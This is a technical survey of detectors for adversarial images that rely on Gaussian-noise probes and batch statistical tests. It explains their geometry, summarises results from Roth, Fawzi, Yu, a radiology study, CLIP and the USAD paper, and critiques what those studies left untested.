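In a noise probe, a defender makes several copies of an incoming image, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs them through the network and measures how much the output changes. The defender can count changes of class, or track the probabilities, the logits or how hidden features vary together. Several detectors rely on the idea that noise changes the output more for an attacked image than for a genuine one.

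### How often noise changes the class

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the image lies at a distance $a$ from it, on either side. By the half-space formula, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then changes the class with the following probability:

$$P(\text{class changes}) = \Phi(-a/\sigma)$$

| Distance from the boundary | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% | 42% | 46% |
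| 0.1 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.23 | 0.0002% | 1.1% | 13% |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 0.00003% | 0.6% |

If a clean image lies 0.23 from the decision boundary and an attacked image lies 0.02 past it, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the class of the clean image in about 1% of draws and that of the attacked image in 42%. One draw is weak evidence, but a detector that flags an image when at least three of 20 noisy copies change class would flag about 0.1% of such clean images and miss about 0.2% of such attacked ones.

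The formula is the same on both sides of the boundary, so the test cannot always separate attacked images from clean ones. A clean photograph 0.02 from a boundary changes class as often as the attacked image does. If the attack continues until the image is 0.5 past the boundary, the image changes class only about once in 3.5 million draws and looks more stable than the clean original. Dropout variance failed in the same way when Feinman and colleagues let BIM keep running after the label had changed.

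Harmless noise should cause few false alarms, because it leaves an image near its original distance from the boundary. Random noise with the same length as the example attack, 0.25, typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only 0.0045 towards or away from the boundary, so the probability of a change of class stays at about 1%. If the image already carries stronger sensor noise, the probability averages 2.0% at $\sigma = 0.05$ and 5.2% at $\sigma = 0.1$, still far below the 42% for the attacked image.

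### Shifts in the logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that looks at the direction in which noise moves the logits. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $c$ any other class. For noise $\eta$, they measure how much class $c$ gains on the predicted class:

$$g_c = \big[z_c(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_c(x) - z_y(x)\big]$$

The test has four steps:

1. Add many draws of noise to the image and compute $g_c$ for every other class.
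2. Standardise each value with the mean and standard deviation that clean training images show for the same pair of classes, since some pairs are easier to confuse than others.
3. Average over the draws, and flag the image if any class exceeds the threshold for its pair.
4. If the image is flagged, replace the prediction with the class that exceeds its threshold by the most.

The researchers used Gaussian, uniform and Bernoulli noise of various strengths, with 256 draws of each, and took a vote across the kinds of noise. A single well-chosen kind worked nearly as well. They set the thresholds to flag less than 1% of held-out clean images. They attacked with 20-step PGD at the smallest $\varepsilon$ that fooled the network on almost every image, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

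| Dataset and network | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Detection hardly changed when PGD ran for 1,000 steps instead of 10. A version that used logistic regression to choose the new label raised the wide ResNet's accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 points.

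Closeness to the boundary can't explain these results. Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were, on average, 0.37 from the nearest boundary, while clean images were 0.27 from it. If only distance mattered, noise would change the class of clean images more often than that of attacked ones.

### Why the shifts have a direction

In a linear classifier, $g_c$ is the dot product of the noise with a fixed vector of weights. It doesn't depend on the image at all, so its distribution is the same for clean and attacked images, with a mean of zero. The detector can therefore work only because real networks are not linear. For weak noise and a smooth network, the average shift is approximately

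$$\mathbb{E}[g_c] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 (z_c - z_y)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The first-derivative terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero, and the remaining terms measure how the logits curve around the image. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but noise of finite size crosses many of the kinks between the linear pieces, which has an effect similar to that of curvature.

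Two years earlier, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) had built a detector on almost the same quantity in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, using the curvature of the decision boundary averaged over random directions. For two CIFAR-10 networks, this average had one sign for 94% to 97% of clean images and the opposite sign for 93% to 96% of attacked ones. The signs given in the paper's text are the reverse of those in its table, apparently because the logits are subtracted in opposite orders.

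The signs differ because a clean image and its attacked version lie on opposite sides of the same boundary. If the boundary bends away from the clean image, the wrong class's region bulges towards that image. An attacked image just inside the bulge is then surrounded mostly by the correct class's region, and noise tends to push it back there.

Even a very slight bend can have a large effect. Suppose the average radius of curvature is 153. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves a CIFAR-10 image about 5.54, almost entirely parallel to the boundary, which bends over that distance by

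$$\frac{5.54^2}{2 \times 153} \approx 0.1$$

The attacked image 0.02 past the boundary now returns to the correct class in 79% of draws instead of 42%. The clean image 0.23 from the boundary changes class in 0.05% of draws instead of 1.1%. An attacked image 0.5 past the boundary still almost never returns.

Newer measurements support this picture. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed the boundary's curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. In normally trained networks, the boundary tended to curve away from the image, although at every point they examined it curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, so a probe that relies on curvature may work less well on networks that already resist attacks.

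Roth and colleagues found the same pattern without measuring curvature. They plotted the average probability of the correct class around attacked images and found a cone-shaped region of error with the correct class on its sides. When they added noise to attacked images, the correct class's probability rose faster than that of any other alternative, which revealed the image's original class. But that probability never became the highest, so the noise generally didn't restore the correct prediction.

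### Stability combined with closeness to the boundary

An image far past the boundary passes a test of stability, so Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, added a test that such an image should fail. They start from two properties of genuine images. Random noise seldom changes their class, yet a gradient-based attack can change it within a few steps. The detector checks both:

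1. Add Gaussian noise and measure the total change in the class probabilities, $\lVert p(x) - p(x+\eta)\rVert_1$. A large change is suspicious.
2. Run an attack on the image towards a randomly chosen class and count the steps until the label changes. A large number is suspicious.
3. Do the same with an attack that accepts any other class.
4. Flag the image if any of the three measurements exceeds its threshold.

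In the half-space model, a genuine image should lie at an intermediate distance from the boundary. The noise test rules out images very close to the boundary, and the step counts rule out images far from it.

On ImageNet, the researchers tested a ResNet-101 using noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. When the attacker knew the network but not the detector, and could change each pixel by at most 0.03, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of C&W images at a false-positive rate of 5%. With a limit of 0.1, which often left visible distortion, it caught 89.6% of PGD images and 57.0% of C&W images. Yu and colleagues note that C&W moves images much farther past the boundary, which may be why the larger limit helped C&W more than PGD.

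The researchers recommend the detector only for networks that tolerate noise well and for images that lie close to a boundary. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise of only $\sigma = 0.01$ before its predictions on clean images suffered. With noise that weak, even an image just 0.02 past a flat boundary would change class in only 2.3% of draws. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds to check a genuine image. Almost all of that time was spent on the step counts, while the noise test took less than a tenth of a second.

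The combination has a weakness in principle because, if the boundary is flat, a point 0.23 past it responds to noise and gradient steps just as a clean image 0.23 in front of it does. Both detectors lost accuracy against adaptive attacks in their developers' own tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later circumvented both, along with eleven other defences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

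### The probe on medical images

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a simpler probe to radiology. They used chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, each labelled healthy or diseased. For each dataset they adapted three networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool.

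The detector compares the network's output before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The researchers repeated this eight times per image and took the median. They flagged an image if the change exceeded two standard deviations of the changes they had measured on clean images. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detector caught, averaged over the four attacks, with the false-positive rate in brackets:

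| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% (2.5%) | 97.9% (2.2%) | 93.0% (4.3%) |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% (3.7%) | 98.1% (1.8%) | 93.7% (4.4%) |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% (4.0%) | 94.1% (2.2%) | 89.0% (2.3%) |

Overall, the average detection rate was 94.8% and the average false-positive rate was 3.0%. The detection rate is more informative, because the low false-positive rate follows mostly from the threshold. If the changes on clean images were normally distributed, 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and 4.6% would lie that far from it in either direction.

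That rate describes only successful attacks on images that the network had classified correctly. FGSM failed to change the predicted class of 29% of images, and the researchers discarded these failed attacks because they leave little for the probe to measure. In a separate test on chest X-rays with ResNet50V2, they kept all 624 test images, including those with failed attacks, and chose the threshold by hand. The detection rate was 86.1%, compared with 98.0% when they kept only the 429 images that the network had originally classified most confidently and correctly. The probe therefore works best when the attack has changed the network's prediction, and it may miss attacks that failed.

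### Does noise neutralise the perturbation?

To explain their results, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that the noise is small compared with the image but large compared with the perturbation, so it destroys the perturbation and leaves the image intact. They support this with structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. Noise of 0.03 gave a similarity of 0.84 when added to a clean image, but only 0.14 when added to an FGSM perturbation of 0.01 alone.

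This shows that the perturbation no longer looks the same, but the network may still respond to it. In a linear classifier with weights $w$, an image with perturbation $\delta$ and noise $\eta$ gives

$$w\cdot(x + \delta + \eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta + w\cdot\eta$$

The noise leaves the attack's contribution, $w\cdot\delta$, unchanged and adds a term with mean zero, which is as likely to strengthen the attack as to weaken it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and weights of equal magnitude, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ moves the output about 129 times as far as noise with $\sigma = 0.03$ typically does, even though the noise vector is three times as long.

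Closeness to the decision boundary explains part of the result. The iterative attacks took steps as small as 0.001 and stopped as soon as the class changed, so they left the image just past the boundary. There the network's output is near 0.5, where the sigmoid function is steepest, and a small movement changes the probability a lot. A confidently classified clean image lies on the flat part of the curve, where the same movement barely changes the probability. The best noise level for DeepFool was only 0.01. The researchers attribute this to DeepFool's smaller perturbations, but closeness to the boundary would also explain it, because DeepFool is designed to barely cross it.

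However, closeness to the boundary alone would produce large changes in both directions. With a flat boundary and a linear response, the median of eight noise draws would move towards the correct class for half of the attacked images and further into the wrong class for the other half. In the case the researchers plotted, BIM on brain scans with InceptionV3, practically all the attacked images moved back towards their original class. Such a consistent shift requires a nonlinear response, which a boundary that bends away from clean images would produce. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska didn't measure curvature, so this explanation is an inference from experiments on other networks.

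The two explanations also work together, since curvature can determine the direction of the shift, but the image has to be close enough to the boundary for the shift to matter. Fawzi and colleagues' curvature detector recovered the correct labels for 92% of DeepFool images on ImageNet with GoogLeNet, 88% with CaffeNet and 74% with VGG-19. Detection became less accurate when they multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5.

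### Attacks that make an image more stable

Random noise restores little accuracy when the attack doesn't stop at the boundary, which suggests that noise doesn't neutralise perturbations. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tested this on 16 datasets in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255, which reduced its average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7%. Adding uniform random noise of up to 4/255, which is at least 2.3 times as long as the attack, raised accuracy only to 3.9%. The noise didn't help against a stronger attack of 4/255.

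Unlike random noise, a perturbation with a chosen direction could undo much of the attack within the same limit of 4/255. When Xing and colleagues chose one to push the image's vector as far as possible from its current position, accuracy under the weaker attack rose to 39.2%.

They also measured how far small noise moved CLIP's vector for an image, as a share of the vector's length. The vectors of attacked images moved less than those of clean ones at noise levels of 1/255 and 4/255, and became unstable only under stronger noise. The researchers call this false stability, and their defence treats unusually small movement as a sign of attack. The radiology detector uses the opposite rule, so it would tend to pass these images as clean.

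This contrast resembles the one between BIM-A and BIM-B in Feinman and colleagues' experiment. The radiology study tested only FGSM, which took a single small step, and attacks that stopped early. A natural next experiment would run BIM and PGD for a fixed number of steps on the same scans. PGD run for a fixed number of steps did not defeat Roth and colleagues' test, so the outcome may depend on whether the defender measures the direction of the shift or only its size.

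### What the radiology study left untested

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska counted false positives only on clean scans. They added noise to these scans as part of the probe, but never tested the detector on scans that were already noisy. Under the half-space model, most such scans would pass, as long as the noise is weak compared with their distance from the boundary. But scans close to the boundary could still cause false alarms, and a network may respond to scanner noise in ways that a flat boundary doesn't capture. The false-positive rates reported for the 2019 detectors also cover only genuine images without added noise.

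The researchers also ran no adaptive attacks. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to create, and they count the inability to create one among the method's strengths. The results on CLIP are evidence against this, because ordinary PGD produced images that survived noise even though it wasn't designed to evade a probe. The study shows that a noise probe can detect attacks that stop near the decision boundary on two-class medical images. It doesn't support the researchers' broader conclusion that hospitals could use such networks without fear of falsified data.

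## Testing a batch of inputs: the USAD detector of 2026

A noise probe may reveal little about a single image, but small differences add up over many images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, which tests whether a batch of incoming images, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of clean ones. It does not determine whether a particular image was attacked.

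Batch testing predates USAD. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) tried it on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. The test needed between 10 and 100 inputs to detect attacks reliably. The paper compares this approach to intrusion detection. An alarm means an attack is under way but doesn't identify the inputs the attacker changed.

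A provider would keep a queue of recent images and run the test whenever enough have arrived. After an alarm, it could slow the sender's requests, run a detector that needs more computation, or have a person check the images. Zhou and colleagues also show how to rank the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed to the result, but their false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole.

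### The permutation test

Let $X$ be a set of $n$ clean reference images and $Y$ a batch of $m$ incoming ones. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. A statistic $T(X, Y)$ measures how much the two sets differ, and the test estimates how large $T$ would be by chance:

1. Compute $T$ for the real sets.
2. Pool all $n + m$ images, shuffle them and divide them into new sets of $n$ and $m$.
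3. Compute $T$ for the shuffled sets, and repeat this $R$ times.
4. Flag the batch if the real value is among the top share $\alpha$ of all $R + 1$ values.

If the batch is clean and all the images are independent draws from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "incoming" are arbitrary, so the real value is equally likely to take any rank. Zhou and colleagues used $R = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which means the detector flags a batch only when the real value is among the top five of 101. It therefore flags at most 5/101, or 4.95%, of clean batches. This guarantee holds for any batch size and requires no examples of attacks.

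However, the reference images must represent what the system normally receives, and the images must be independent. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, warn that dependence between images raises the false-alarm rate of a permutation test above $\alpha$. A user who uploads 20 photographs of the same scene could therefore trigger a false alarm. Gao and colleagues used a resampling method that allows for dependence, but Zhou and colleagues used ordinary permutations.

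The guarantee limits false alarms, but the test's ability to detect attacks depends on the statistic. Earlier batch tests used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which maps every image into a high-dimensional space and compares the average positions of the two sets. Carlini and Wagner found that such a test missed attacks on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues improved the test by using features from the network's second-to-last layer and tuning the similarity function.

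Their version still needs many images. MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it responds mainly to shifts in the average and needs a large batch to detect other changes. They replaced it with two statistics designed to detect changes they expect attacks to cause.

### Variance discrepancy

The first statistic compares how widely the features spread in the two sets. Let $f(x)$ be the activations of the second-to-last layer for image $x$. The similarity of two images is

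$$\ell(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2}{b^2}\right)$$

where $b$ is a bandwidth, as in Feinman and colleagues' density score. Two images with identical features have a similarity of 1. The spread of a set $Z$ is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of different images:

$$\hat V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \ell(z_i, z_j)$$

Variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the two spreads:

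$$\text{VD} = \big(\hat V(X) - \hat V(Y)\big)^2$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and VD is 0.01.

Because of the square, an unusually narrow spread counts as much as an unusually wide one, which is an advantage over detectors that flag only high uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues motivate VD with the off-manifold hypothesis, but the test works as long as attacks change the spread in either direction.

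They call this spread "global uncertainty", but it is quite different from predictive entropy or mutual information. It measures how much the images in a set differ, and it can be large even if the network is certain about every one. It also depends on the mix of classes. Fifty photographs of cats should have more similar features than 50 photographs from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so an unusual mix could trigger an alarm.

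### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The second statistic uses a noise probe. For each image, the detector makes $K = 200$ copies with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 1/255$ and computes the features of every copy. It then calculates their covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x+\delta_k) - \bar f_x\big)\big(f(x+\delta_k) - \bar f_x\big)^{\!\top}$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the noise in copy $k$ and $\bar f_x$ is the average over the copies. The diagonal of the matrix contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features vary together. To keep the matrices small, Zhou and colleagues first reduce the number of features with principal component analysis.

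Noise this weak changes the features almost linearly, so

$$\Sigma_x \approx \sigma^2 J_x J_x^{\top}$$

where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The matrix therefore describes how sensitive the features are to small changes around that image. Like Roth and colleagues' test, the probe would fail on a linear network, where $J_x$ is the same everywhere.

The reference set and the batch now each have a collection of matrices. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is the squared MMD between these collections. With $\rho$ as a measure of similarity between two matrices, it is

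$$\text{PCD} = \text{avg}_{X,X}\,\rho + \text{avg}_{Y,Y}\,\rho - 2\,\text{avg}_{X,Y}\,\rho$$

The first two terms are the average similarity between different images within each set, and the last covers pairs with one image from each set. If the batch is clean, images are about as similar across the sets as within them, so PCD is close to zero. Like VD, PCD can rise when images are unusually stable as well as when they are unusually sensitive.

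Zhou and colleagues tested the two statistics on a toy classifier with two-dimensional inputs. When they spread out the points in the batch but kept their distance from the decision boundary fixed, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the points closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.5 to 0.02, without changing their spread, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed at about 0.003.

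### Combining the statistics

The combined statistic is

$$T = v^{\top} S^{-1} v, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}\text{VD}\\ \text{PCD}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of VD and PCD over many random pairs of clean sets. If the two were uncorrelated, $T$ would be the sum of their squares, each divided by its variance on clean data. A statistic that normally varies little would then count for more. The off-diagonal entries of $S$ adjust for any overlap between the two. The permutation test applies to $T$ as a whole, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds if $S$ comes from clean images outside the test.

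The weighting makes only a small difference. For batches of 50 images attacked with PGD at 1/255, the detection rate was 0.797 with the weighting and 0.752 with an equally weighted sum. In a similar experiment, adding MMD as a third statistic lowered the rate from 0.769 to 0.611.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhou and colleagues report test power, the share of attacked batches that the test flags. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 under PGD with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. Every image in these batches was an adversarial example that the network misclassified.

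| Images in batch | MMD on features | PCD | VD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.292 | 0.486 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With ten images per batch, the combined test flagged every attacked batch, but so did VD alone, so the noise probe added nothing measurable against this attack. The probe was more useful against FGSM at 4/255 on ImageNet, where power with batches of 50 was 0.931 for PCD, 0.516 for VD and 0.966 for the combination.

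PCD's results also varied between experiments. For batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images under PGD at 3/255, its power is 0.924 in one of the paper's tables and 0.313 in another. Very small attacks were harder to detect, even for the combined test. Its power under PGD at 1/255 was 0.663 on CIFAR-10 and 0.217 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

Against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector, the combined test had a power of 0.818 with ten images and 0.998 with 20. With ten images, VD's power fell from 1.000 against ordinary PGD to 0.186 against adaptive attacks, and PCD's fell from 0.486 to 0.388.

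In a separate test with a different adaptive attack and batches of 50 images, the combined detector flagged only 44.8% of batches. A recent single-image detector caught none of the attacked images. Larger batches improved detection in the first experiment, but 50 images were not enough to catch this attack reliably.

### When only a few images are attacked

An attacker may hide a few images among many clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested such mixtures with PGD at 8/255 and 100 reference images. The table gives the power of the combined test for different shares of attacked images:

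| Images in batch | Effective sample size | 10% attacked | 5% attacked | 2% attacked | 1% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.839 | 0.273 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 67 | 0.889 | 0.319 | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| 500 | 83 | 0.928 | 0.366 | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.961 | 0.396 | 0.111 | 0.067 |

When 10% of the images in a batch were attacked, increasing the batch size raised the test's power from 0.650 to 0.961, but at 1% the power stayed near the false-alarm rate of 0.05. The smallest batch at 1% contained no attacked images, because the researchers rounded half an image down to zero.

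The effective sample size in the second column explains why larger batches helped so little at 1%. It is

$$N = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

and with 100 reference images it can never exceed 100, however large the batch. If a share $\eta$ of the batch carries attacks and $\Delta$ measures how much attacked images differ from clean ones, the power depends roughly on $N\eta^2\Delta^2$. Halving the attacked share therefore requires four times the effective sample size.

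Going from 10% to 1% requires about 100 times the effective sample size, assuming the approximation holds at that scale. To reach a power of 0.650 at 1%, $N$ would have to rise from 33 to about 3,300, which would take roughly 6,700 reference images and a batch of the same size.

Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks this rare are a problem for single-image detectors too. If 10 of 1,000 images are attacked, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Even if it catches all 10 attacks, only about one in six flagged images will be an attack. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1% or lower to keep false alarms from outnumbering attacks, or about 0.1% or lower if only one image in 1,000 were attacked.

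A single-image detector that catches most attacks still narrows the search from 1,000 images to about 60. The batch test would flag only 6.7% of such batches, hardly more than when there is no attack.

Batch tests have the same base-rate problem when attacked batches are rare. A service that receives 10,000 clean images a day and tests them in batches of 50 runs 200 tests, which can produce about ten false alarms a day at $\alpha = 0.05$. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.001 would reduce this to about one every five days, but it would require at least 999 permutations per test and miss more attacks.

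### Harmless shifts and the missing noise control

The null hypothesis is that the batch and the reference set have the same distribution, so rejecting it doesn't show that anyone attacked the images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that any shift in the spread of features or in their response to noise can trigger an alarm. The test checks whether a batch is unusual, which is one of the three questions a detector may answer.

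The USAD paper tested one harmless shift, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. With batches of 50, PCD flagged 7.8% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%, both above the intended 5%. The two statistics still separated these batches almost perfectly from batches attacked with PGD at 4/255, with ROC-AUCs above 0.999. With the thresholds raised so that only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded them, PCD still caught 99.6% of the attacked batches and VD caught 99.9%. A defender needs examples of the harmless shift to set the thresholds this way.

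CIFAR-10.1 contains ordinary photographs, so testing on it doesn't show how the detector responds to images from a noisy camera. The detector adds noise to images as a probe, but the researchers never test it on a batch of images that are already noisy, even in the paper's 13 groups of additional experiments. It is therefore unknown how often the detector would flag harmless Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm as the attacks, or whether VD and PCD could tell such noise from an attack.

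Matched noise should change the features less than an attack does, but a batch test can accumulate small effects. Zhou and colleagues prove that the power of their test approaches 1 as both sets grow, provided there is any real difference in the properties it measures. The theorem also applies to noise, so if noise changes either property at all, large enough sets will almost always trigger an alarm.

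An earlier experiment shows that batch tests can respond strongly to noise. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested batches from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either Gaussian noise or FGSM perturbations. They changed 10%, 50% or all of the images in a batch and averaged the results. The table gives the share of tests that detected the change with 1,000 images:

| Change to the images | Test on class probabilities | Test on autoencoder features |
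|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 1 | 10% | 7% |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 23% | 30% |
| Noise, σ = 100 | 87% | 100% |
| FGSM | 83% | 40% |

The noise levels are probably on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which would make the strongest noise much larger than a typical attack. Rabanser and colleagues did not match the size of the noise to that of the attacks, and their tests used neither VD nor PCD. Still, the strongest noise was about as easy to detect as FGSM with one test and much easier with the other. The features a test uses can therefore determine whether noise or an attack is more likely to trigger it.

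Some developers do check their detectors on noisy images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy and a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in a test with Gaussian noise from a standard set of corrupted images, but this noise isn't matched to the attacks either. A direct control for USAD would replace every attacked image in a batch with its clean original plus noise of the same L2 norm as the attack, and compare the alarm rates at several batch sizes.

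Such a control would still not distinguish attack detection from error detection, because Zhou and colleagues included only attacks that fooled the network. They don't report how often the test would flag a batch of clean images that the network misclassifies.
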